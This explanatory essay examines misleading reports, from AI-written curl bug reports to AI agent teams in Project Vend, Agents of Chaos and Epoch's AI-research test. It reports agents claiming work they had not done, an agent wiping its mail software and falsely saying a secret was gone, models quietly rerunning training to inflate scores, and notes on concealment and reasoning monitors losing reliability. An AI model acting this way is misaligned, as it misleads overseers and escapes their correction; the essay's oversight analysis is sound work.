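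The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards for fighting money laundering, and two regional bodies assessed the US after a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). Appel (2026) reports in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that they found the country's efforts fell short. The assessment covers far more than banks' reports, so it can't show whether banks file too many or too few.

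Nobody appears to have measured whether automation has made the reports more useful to investigators. The Italian study suggests how to do it. Researchers could check how many reports contributed to a case before and after banks adopted AI, and compare the change with that at banks that hadn't adopted it. They would need separate counts for reports that people opened and reports that matched an automatic search. Otherwise, a program that filled its narratives with popular search terms would appear to have made the reports more useful.

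## Software bug reports written and sorted by AI

Banks send too many reports partly because regulators can punish them for failing to report. Outsiders who find a flaw in a program face no such penalty, but AI has made convincing reports almost effortless to write, and the people who have to read them are often volunteers. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of devices, including phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes publicly about the reports his team receives. In 2025 few of them identified a real vulnerability and many were nonsense. By late 2026 most described real faults, and the team was under more strain than before.

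### How an outsider reports a flaw

A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker could exploit. Someone who finds one normally reports it privately to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code, so that they can fix it before attackers learn of it. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes curl's procedure. The reporter submits a description through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports, and a team of seven experienced maintainers assesses it. They quickly dismiss most reports and move ordinary bugs to a public list. If a report seems to have merit, they question the reporter, run any test code that came with it, agree on a severity and write a fix. They then publish the flaw under a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

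A *bug bounty* is a reward for reporting a real vulnerability. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, curl's bounty ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

The maintainers are the overseers here because they decide whether something is wrong and can repair it. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, and one bad report can use up all three.

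### From false reports to too many true ones

In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. By early July 2025, that year's figure was about 5%, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), and about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 to 240 person-hours for each vulnerability it confirms.

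Many of the false reports looked thorough. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a report of a crash, with output from a debugger (a tool for examining a running program). The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger output was made up.

The curl team ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. The programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in nearly seven years, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Stenberg explained there that he wanted to remove the incentive to make things up. Money alone can't explain the sharp rise in reports to curl, because HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same period.

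Reports dropped off for a few weeks. From March they came back in greater numbers, but now most were good. It is hard to tell how much the end of the bounty contributed, because AI models were also getting much better at finding flaws.

| Period | Reports arriving | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 to 2 a week | about 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
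| Spring 2026 | more than 1 a day | 15% to 16% |

At these rates the team assesses about seven reports for each vulnerability, compared with 20 in 2025. But it receives at least three times as many reports, and Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take longer to assess, from hours to days each. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's post about rewriting curl in another language. That is almost as many as the bounty produced in its whole existence.

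The team did not receive an accurate report that appeared to come from AI until August 2025. Before then, signs of AI authorship were strong evidence that a report was false. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), published that October, says that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. If real and false reports all involve AI, its use is no longer evidence either way and should not affect how seriously anyone takes a report.

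For the same reason, maintainers can't simply discard AI-written reports. The team brought a release forward by a few weeks because one report described a flaw that Stenberg called "rather significant". That release, on 14 October, fixed the flaw and 21 less serious ones.

Later that month, the team received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 24 October 2026. At the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, that would be 15 to 120 hours of work a day. In response, the team has required reporters since 26 October to submit low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). It still handles serious flaws in private because attackers can read public reports too.

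The policy relies on reporters to judge severity before they submit. Stenberg thinks a serious flaw is unlikely to appear in public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate a problem. If he is right, a reporter's rating of "low" is good evidence that a flaw is minor, while "critical" is much weaker evidence that it is serious.

### Forty-five findings in one e-mail

On 5 November 2026 the curl team received an automatic e-mail from an Anthropic scanning service that the project had asked to join. The e-mail reported 45 security vulnerabilities in its subject line. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on them.

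| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The findings were much stronger evidence of a problem in the code than of a vulnerability. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The one finding that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

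The 11% partly reflects a stricter standard. The team had recently begun to reject vulnerabilities that it considered too unlikely to matter, so it might have accepted more of the findings a year earlier. But other scans had similar results. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one. A week-long expert review, presumably with OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues, and Stenberg wrote in an e-mail on 12 June 2026 that one of them had so far been confirmed as a vulnerability.

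The difference matters because maintainers have to do more than fix a vulnerability. They also have to find out when it first appeared and write a public advisory, and everyone who distributes curl may have to respond. Many AI-written reports involve combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use. But the team can't dismiss every minor vulnerability, because the CVE system has an appeals process and someone else could publish the entry instead.

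### Sorting at the receiving end

Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the hard part is now working out which possible flaws are real, not finding them. Maintainers can now run the same models as outsiders, so a stranger's report may add little to what they could find themselves. But curl's experience suggests that outside reports still add something, because outsiders kept finding vulnerabilities that the several AI scanners the project already used had missed.

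Software can help sort reports. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project closes a report as "not applicable", and bounty platforms now offer AI tools that look for duplicates and suggest which reports to read first. Public figures on how often these tools discard a real vulnerability are hard to find. The counts from curl measure errors by the AI that wrote the reports, and the curl team still judges vulnerability reports itself.

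A receiver would need to know the sorting program's error rate, because even if that rate stays the same, the program discards more real vulnerabilities as the share of real reports rises. Suppose it passes on 90% of real vulnerabilities and 20% of everything else. At the 2025 rate of 5%, ten of 200 reports are real. The program passes on nine of them, along with 38 other reports, and discards one. At a rate of 15%, 30 are real and the program discards three.

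Nobody would notice the missing vulnerabilities by reading the reports that got through. In the second case, the program would have rejected 139 reports, so a maintainer who read a random 50 of them would expect to find about one of the three. Finding none would therefore be only mildly reassuring evidence that the program had not rejected real vulnerabilities.

### Why effort used to be evidence

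When a report took days to write, maintainers could learn something about the sender from the effort involved. Economists call such effort a *costly signal*, an idea from Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. In his account, able workers can acquire a signal such as education more easily than others can. If a better job is worth the effort to able workers but not to others, only the able ones will acquire the signal. Employers can then use it to tell the two groups apart, even if it has no other value.

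The chance of a reward can similarly separate serious bug reporters from careless ones. Suppose a bounty pays $500, and a serious researcher's report has a 50% chance of being right while a careless sender's has a 2% chance. A report is then worth $250 on average to the researcher and $10 to the careless sender. If writing one takes $100 worth of work, only the researcher will send one, and half the reports will be real. If AI cuts the cost to $1, both will send one. With 50 careless senders for every serious researcher, the share of real reports falls to about 3%.

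The numbers are invented, but Stenberg told LWN of a similar decline, from one real report in six to one in 20 or 30. Checking a report does not get cheaper when writing one does. Stenberg's slides quote the company Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

### Job applications before and after AI

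The best measurements of a written signal losing its value come from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com. The applications date from January 2021 to July 2024, so the researchers could compare those from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

They had a language model score each application from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the writer had tailored it to the job. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. Even that small effort was informative, because workers who spent longer wrote more closely tailored applications and were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

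| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |
| Change in that chance when effort doubles | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

The last two rows show that employers lost a way to predict good work. Effort still predicted it almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see effort, and the text no longer revealed it. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The later sample of completed jobs is smaller (1,659 compared with 8,185) but large enough to rule out an effect of the original size.

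Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and removed all written signals from it. In this simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures describe an extreme case and depend on the model's estimates of ability. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only about 1%, partly because workers no longer spent effort writing applications and the less able workers who got the jobs tended to have lower costs.

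*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same site, so it is not fully independent of the first study. It found that the correlation between tailored letters and replies from employers fell by 52% after the site launched its AI tool in April 2023. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters those were, so applicants who still wrote their own lost much of the credit for it.

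Hiring is an imperfect comparison for bug reports. An employer needs only one good applicant, and the second-best may do nearly as well, but a maintainer who overlooks a real vulnerability leaves every user exposed. Unlike the employers, maintainers can also often test what a report describes before acting on it.

### What can replace effort

#### A deposit

A deposit that senders lose if their report is wrong would make false reports expensive again, much like the fee that Takáts proposed for banks. With a $50 deposit in the earlier example, the careless sender would lose $49 on average, for an expected reward of $10. The serious researcher would lose $25 on average and still come out $225 ahead.

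Without a bounty, though, the researcher would be paying $25 to help the project. Stenberg has so far rejected charging, because international payments and disputes would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A deposit would also do little to reduce the current flood of reports. If the team refunded deposits for real bugs, it would have returned 41 of the 45 for reports from Anthropic's scanner.

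#### The sender's record

A good record is harder to produce than a good letter, and employers on Freelancer.com turned to workers' records. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between workers' reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. But reputation may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that the characteristics employers could see, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on records also puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

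A bug reporter whose reputation falls on HackerOne can easily escape the bad record by opening a new account. A good record is more useful. A maintainer with ten reports to read might sensibly start with the one from someone who has been right before, though that record can't establish whether the new report is right.

#### A test the receiver can run

A *reproducer* is a small program or set of commands that triggers a fault. If a report describes a crash, a maintainer can run the reproducer on a clean copy of curl to see whether it crashes. The debugger session in the fake report looked like the result of such a test, but it was only text, and a language model can write such text whether or not the fault exists.

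Reproducers used to be one of the hardest parts of a bug report, but a reporter can now also get one from an AI with a prompt or two. They keep their value because it never depended on the effort of writing them. A sound program will hardly ever crash on valid input, whoever wrote the test, so a crash is very strong evidence of a fault.

The maintainer has to run the test independently, in an isolated environment in case the code is malicious. They also have to check that the test uses curl in a way that curl's documentation allows. A test that doesn't cause a crash is weaker evidence, because some faults appear only on certain systems or with unusual timing. A project that refused every report without a working test would therefore miss some real flaws.

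A successful test also does not show whether the fault matters. Anthropic's findings came with reproducers, but the maintainers still classed most of them as ordinary bugs. Someone has to judge whether an attacker could benefit from the fault and whether any real application uses curl in a way that triggers it. Stenberg finds AI still weak at this, as are human reporters.

Software can run the first check without a person. When outsiders propose changes to curl's code, about 200 automatic jobs test each change before a maintainer reviews it. In January Stenberg credited these tests with sparing curl the many bad proposals that other projects had received. By October AI-assisted proposals had increased steeply, and he complained that their quality was uneven and that some contributors did not seem to understand their own changes.

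The team now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. Unlike a deposit, this limit also discourages changes that are correct but trivial, because each one takes a slot the contributor could use for something better. The same limit on vulnerability reports would be riskier, since someone who had found three serious flaws would have to hold one back.

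## AI agents that report to other AI agents

A curl maintainer who doubts a report can run the test that came with it. Someone who gives a job to a team of AI agents often has less evidence to check, because another agent reads the team's reports first and the person sees only what that agent writes.

In a team of AI agents, a *manager agent* splits a job into parts, gives each part to a *sub-agent* and combines the results. Each sub-agent usually keeps its own working record and sends the manager a short report.

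Suppose a company asks a manager agent to check 500 supplier contracts for a risky clause. The manager gives 100 contracts to each of five sub-agents. Each sub-agent keeps a 40,000-word record of what it opened and searched, and sends the manager a 400-word report. The manager condenses the five reports into 200 words for the company's lawyer, a thousandth of the combined length of the records.

The lawyer delegates to save time, but a warning can now be lost twice, when the sub-agent summarizes its work for the manager and when the manager summarizes that report for the lawyer. If a sub-agent that skipped some contracts admits it one time in five, roughly the rate Smyth and colleagues found for file reviews, and the manager passes on half of those admissions, the lawyer learns of one gap in ten. The manager also has to judge which problems need a person's attention, and language models differ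 widely in when they escalate.

### An AI shopkeeper with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which AI agents ran small shops in the company's offices. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius, a version of Claude, lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model.

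Cash's job was to pressure Claudius to perform. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel for the two agents. Cash also announced that every financial decision needed its approval.

In one message, Cash, the agent responsible for financial discipline, congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75. Cash reported revenue for the quarter of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80. The $64 error did no harm, but a spreadsheet would have calculated the figure correctly.

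#### What an approval was worth

Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Because Cash approved about 89% of the requests, people could learn little about a request from its approval. Suppose half of the requests were unwise and every refusal was correct. Approval would then lower the chance that a request was unwise only from 50% to 44%. If some refusals were mistakes, people could learn even less from an approval.

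After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both gave up all of the revenue. Suppose a shop sells everything for $10 and gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 full refunds a month, at a total cost of $300. If discounts fall to 20 and refunds rise to 30, the cost goes up to $340, but a person who tracked only discounts would think the new manager was doing very well.

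The shops did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager.

#### What the agents wrote overnight

Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been writing to each other all night. In one exchange, Cash declared "eternal transcendence" and an "ultimate final achievement". Claudius confirmed both and added a list of "ultimate completion metrics". According to the list, the pair had worked for 12 hours and 47 minutes, gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline", reached four continents and written 27 notes.

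Claudius and the other agent were mostly responding to each other's praise, so their growing enthusiasm was not evidence of how the shop was doing. This was true even though Claudius's message resembled a status report, with headings, figures and a second party's endorsement. An overseer would have had to check the sales records to find out whether the $527 existed.

Like the $23 million textbook, the messages were so odd that a person who read them would suspect a fault, but a program that checked only for a revenue figure and the word "complete" would have accepted them.

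#### What improved the business

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The stock system showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. Payment links let it collect money before placing an order.

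These changes gave Claudius facts from outside its conversation with Cash, such as a supplier's price or a completed payment. Adding Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise, also worked well. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a clearly separate job, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

It is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic moved to newer models during the same period and rewrote the agents' instructions, which eventually stopped the overnight rambling. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals.

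### A start-up whose staff invented progress

Journalist Evan Ratliff started a company, HurumoAI, with AI agents as his co-founders and employees. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he describes agents phoning him unprompted to say they had done work that day when they had not. He guessed that they had made up about 10% of what they told him.

The 10% figure is one journalist's impression, not a count, and it comes from a project he set up to make a podcast. If it is about right, and the inventions are scattered at random, a report with ten statements has a 65% chance of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ratliff would then have had to check most reports in detail, even though most of their statements were true.

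The agents also had trouble receiving reports. Ratliff had them supervise a human intern, and they would forget what they had asked her to do, so they couldn't tell if what she reported back didn't match the assignment. The company still released a working app, which sends an agent to watch videos for people who are about to procrastinate and e-mails them a summary.

### Comparing agents' reports with their computers

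In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) could check the agents' reports against the systems the agents ran on. They gave six agents their own virtual computers, e-mail accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to provoke failures. They wanted to show which failures were possible, so the study gives no failure rates.

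In one test, a researcher e-mailed an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked Ash to delete the e-mail. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail. After further pressure, it wiped the mail software on its computer and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then opened the mailbox on the e-mail provider's website and found the message still there. The owner also had to reinstall the mail software.

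Ash published its version of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, another agent listed Ash among its "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". The accusing agent disapproved of the deletion but treated it as a fact, presumably because it had read Ash's post. Neither agent had looked in the mailbox, so the second account did not confirm the first, though a reader might have thought it did because a critic has no reason to flatter Ash.

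The researchers found similar gaps between other statements and the state of the system.

| What the agent reported | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The set-up for monitoring a file was complete | Two background programs were running with no instruction ever to stop |
| It had removed researchers' names and "the record is gone" | The names were still in the conversation it was working from |
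| It was "done responding" (more than a dozen times) | It replied to the next person who wrote |

Some of these statements were partly true. Ash had deleted the names from its long-term memory files, and the monitoring programs did run. But a person who relied on the reports would have stopped checking too early.

An agent's silence was also hard to interpret. By default, the software prompted each agent every half hour to check whether anything needed attention. If nothing did, the agent replied with a fixed phrase that the software hid from the owner. But scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, and the owner would have seen nothing after a missed check either. Showing the time of the last completed check would have let owners tell the two cases apart.

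#### Nine days of conversation

The team also tested whether two agents would keep replying to each other. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. The agents moved on from the opening question and began designing a procedure for coordinating with each other.

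This case shows that a loop can be hard to recognise from its output. The agents produced a coordination procedure, which a useful project might also produce, unlike the shop agents' talk of transcendence. The sign of trouble was that nobody had asked for the procedure. The researchers had asked for the loop itself, so the case doesn't show that agents often fall into loops by accident.

People can make the opposite mistake. In an earlier incident that inspired the experiment, a user was prompting the agents every few messages, but the agents' owner saw a long run of messages, thought it was an endless loop and shut Flux down. The owner couldn't tell from the length of the conversation whether people were still taking part, but could have found out by checking the list of senders.

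### Research reports that left out the reruns

An agent can also mislead with accurate numbers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train AI. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

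Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved no useful improvement. Both models' write-ups suggested more success than that.

The models had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs. Results vary by chance from one run to the next, so the best of several will tend to overstate how good the method is. Suppose a new method only matches the existing one on average, and its scores have a standard deviation of one point. The better of two runs will typically beat the average by about 0.6 points, and the best of ten by about 1.5. The scores are real, but a reader who doesn't know how many runs there were will think the new method is an improvement.

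Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up. Fable mentioned them briefly, for some of the measurements, although in its working record it described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Owen and Bye found in the records that both models had noted the effect on their scores and gone ahead, but are unsure whether to call this cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

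A manager agent could have compared every number in these reports with the results and found nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would have had to count the runs in the log. Epoch's staff found it by reading the records. Owen and Bye conclude that people would need to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

A high score can also hide whether a model invented its method or reused a known one. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, achieved the best result by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently seen in training. Its write-up did not mention that method. This might not matter to someone who wanted better software, but Epoch wanted to know whether the model could invent something.

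Other tests of AI research have had similar results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114 of them (84%), according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. Only three of the nine agents they tested produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

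### Agents' accounts of who was responsible

When agents work together, an overseer may want to know which of them caused a result. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested what agents' own accounts reveal about this. They ran 400 pairs of agents through a game and compared them with 764 people who had played it.

In the game, players search for food at one of nine positions. Positions further out offer more food but a greater risk of a predator attack. Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the joint rounds, the pair's position was halfway between their two choices. After each joint round, both agents stated how much of the credit or blame was their own. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers' instructions made some cautious, some neutral and some bold.

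Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices. But how an agent divided credit and blame barely predicted how much weight it gave its partner when choosing. People who gave their partner more weight tended to be less self-serving when they divided responsibility, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers allowed for how far apart the partners' choices were. The contrast with people is real but modest, because even among people the correlation explains only about 6% of the variation.

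The agents' accounts gave some indication of who had taken the bigger risk, because an agent that had done so generally accepted more responsibility. Compared with an agent that matched its partner, one that went four positions further out claimed about 20 percentage points more of the credit after a success, but only 14 points more of the blame after an attack. For people, the figures were 17 and 26 points. After an attack, when an overseer is most likely to ask, the agents' accounts therefore revealed less about who had taken the risk than they did after a success, while people's accounts revealed more.

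Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' self-reports alone for oversight. They tested one model playing one game, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents, but the method would still apply. An overseer can ask the agents to say who caused each result, then compare their answers with a log of the agents' choices.

### Why the reports go wrong

#### Facts that stay with the sub-agent

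Some reports mislead because the manager never receives the facts that would correct them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. Each sub-agent has its own instructions and tools, and sees material that the manager does not automatically receive. To know everything the sub-agents knew, the manager would have to process every document they opened, every command they ran and all their intermediate reasoning.

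A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. If ten sub-agents each fill a window as large as the manager's, the manager can hold at most a tenth of their records at a time. It could read them in turn, but models tend to lose information from long texts. A manager that read everything would also repeat much of the work it had delegated. People face the same difficulty, and Rauba and colleagues point out that supervision stops being practical when it takes longer than the task.

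This explains how a false report can go unnoticed, but not why so many errors overstate success. An agent that had merely lost track of its work should sometimes report a finished job as unfinished.

#### Managers with the same blind spots

An AI manager can have all the relevant facts and still miss a problem. An Anthropic employee asked Claudius, an AI agent, for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash, the agent managing Claudius, called the idea "brilliant", looked up suppliers and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

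The second agent's work made the proposal look better researched but did not fix its legal problems. Anthropic observes that Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses, as one would expect from two copies of the same model. Models from different companies also share some weaknesses.

Agents can share a bad method as well as a gap in knowledge. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher pretending to be Andy, the owner of two agents named Doug and Mira, e-mailed them to say that an impostor had taken over his e-mail and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected this claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the e-mail said was compromised whether it was really Andy, and it replied that it was.

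A thief in control of the account would have given the same reply, so the reply was almost no evidence about whether the account had been stolen. One agent praised the other's agreement as "good redundancy", but both had relied on the same weak test. If the account had been stolen, both would have kept obeying the thief.

#### Training that rewards accepted reports

A third explanation is the way companies train agents. During training, a scoring system rewards some outputs, and the model becomes more likely to produce others like them. If the score depends mainly on the final report, a convincing claim of success may earn a higher score than an honest admission of failure.

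Suppose an accepted report earns 1 point, an honest admission of unfinished work earns 0.2 and a false claim that the scorer catches earns nothing. If the scorer catches a share d of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − d on average. It therefore beats honesty unless

1 − d < 0.2, or equivalently d > 0.8

A scorer that misses more than one false claim in five will train the model to overclaim. If the scorer instead deducts 3 points for each false claim it catches, a false claim earns 1 − 4d points on average, where d is the fraction caught, and honesty scores higher when the scorer catches more than 20%. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned points.

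This would explain why errors tend to overstate success, and the simulator described earlier did learn to add assurances of success to score better with an AI judge. Anthropic and Shapira and colleagues also suspect that training models to be helpful contributed to some of the failures they saw, such as giving way to pressure. But none of these studies changed the scoring and measured the effect on the reports, so this remains the least tested of the three explanations.

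### The comparison with employers and workers

Economists have long studied the *principal-agent problem*, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose actions or knowledge it can't fully observe and whose interests may differ from its own. Rauba and colleagues argue that teams of AI agents fit this description and that their designers should use economists' remedies.

Their example is a gold mine. A miner who works hard finds $2,000 worth of gold two-thirds of the time and $500 worth otherwise. For a miner who doesn't, the chances are reversed. The owner can't see how hard the miner works. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, so the owner pays as little as possible (nothing, in this simple version) and expects a profit of $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner earns about $33 more on average by working hard. If that is enough to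 make up for the effort, the miner works hard and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

The bonus works because it depends on the gold rather than on what the miner says. For AI agents, this suggests, for example, judging a repair by whether the service runs instead of by a report that it does.

Economists distinguish hidden actions from hidden information. An employee who slacks off when nobody is looking takes a hidden action, and so does a sub-agent that leaves files unread. The seller of a faulty used car has hidden information, and Rauba and colleagues compare this to a model that appears trustworthy in testing so that a company will release it. They argue that concealment is rational for an agent if its goals conflict with the principal's, it has private information, and it knows how the principal monitors it.

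#### Where the comparison fails

The mine owner can offer a bonus because the miner wants money, but an AI agent has no wage, and Rauba and colleagues accept that it is unclear what a contract with one would mean. The closest thing to a bonus is the score an agent receives in training, but training shapes the model before anyone gives it a job. A company that rents an agent can choose its tools and instructions, but usually can't change the rewards that shaped its behavior.

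The theory also focuses on conflicts of interest, but many false reports occur without one. On Wikipedia, CyberBot II labelled its deletions as rescues because its developer had written the label in advance. Smyth and colleagues counted a report as misleading if the agent's record contradicted it or if it left a gap undisclosed, whatever the reason. At the Anthropic shop, Cash had profit targets but still approved refunds that cost the business money.

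Rauba and colleagues answer doubts about the economists' assumption of rationality by arguing that it may suit language models better than people, because developers explicitly train the models to optimise an objective. But a model trained to optimise an objective won't necessarily pursue it when deployed. Cash, for example, was more lenient than a profit-maximising manager would be.

Agents could still conceal their actions deliberately. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models in simulated companies withheld information or deceived people, sometimes when they faced replacement. An overseer should handle concealment differently from honest mistakes. Better tools and clearer instructions may prevent mistakes, but an agent that hides its actions could use the same tools to hide them better.

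#### Could the manager simply see everything?

Some critics expect technology to solve the problem by letting the manager observe its sub-agents completely. Rauba and colleagues answer that much of a model's computation takes place in numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably. They add that if observation required no resources, there would be little reason to delegate. This second point is too strong, because a manager that could see everything might still delegate to save time, though observing everything would use some of the time saved.

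Reading the agents' written reasoning is easier than interpreting their internal numbers, and it is how Epoch learned why Fable had repeated its runs. But it has limits, since the pricing agents explained their strategies accurately and the strategies were still harmful. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what they do. Agents have also reportedly developed a shorthand among themselves that people can't follow. A manager agent might still understand it, and the person would then depend even more on the manager's summary.

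### When a second agent helped

Adding agents can improve the work without making the reports accurate. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate file reviews to sub-agents, the agents covered more of the files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete came with a misleading report. The extra coverage probably matters, because agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

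Agents have also caught each other's mistakes. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, the agent Doug told another agent, Mira, how to download a research paper. Mira followed the instructions, but noticed that the resulting file was only 1.9 kilobytes, far too small for a paper. Mira opened the file and found a page asking it to prove it was human. Doug had assumed both agents' computers had the same software. After Mira described the differences, the two worked out another way to get the paper.

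Doug later helped Mira in turn. A researcher who was not their owner had separately asked both agents to move a file, and Mira had agreed but Doug had refused. When their owner reminded them to deal with their e-mail, they posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was using the same series of requests on both of them to find out how their computers were organised. Mira agreed to stop and asked the owner how cautious it should be in future.

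Both agents ran on the same model, which shows that agents sharing a model don't always miss the same things. Doug's warning was useful because Doug had also received the request and could compare the two approaches. A reviewer that had seen only Mira's summary would have had less reason to object. Mira's question also reached the one person who could set a rule for both agents.

A second agent that spots a mistake helps only if it acts on it. Flux once mistook its own chat messages for those of another copy of itself, and posted its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed twin. Ash worked out exactly what was happening but didn't step in. The confusion lasted about six minutes, until Flux resolved it without help.

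A reviewing agent also has to receive the work it is meant to review. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers gave agents AI tools for reviewing their work and explicit rules about how often to use them, but the agents ignored the rules. An organisation that wants a second agent to review work would do better to have separate software start each review, so that the agent under review can't skip it.

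## Checks an overseer can make outside the channel

Separate software can ensure that a second agent reviews every piece of work, but the manager then has to trust two messages instead of one. Somebody has to look at the work itself to find out whether those messages are true. A better summary can't replace this, because it can't contain more information about the work than the reports it summarizes. Nobody has time to look at everything, but a few well-chosen checks can reveal a lot.

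### Checking a random sample

Suppose AI agents file a very large number of reports, and a share p of them are false. An overseer picks n reports at random and compares each with the work it describes. The chance of finding at least one false report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Share of reports that are false | Random checks needed | Time at ten minutes each |
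|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

The total number of reports makes little difference to how many checks an overseer needs. If 20 of 1,000 reports are false, about 138 checks are enough, and a million reports with the same error rate need 149.

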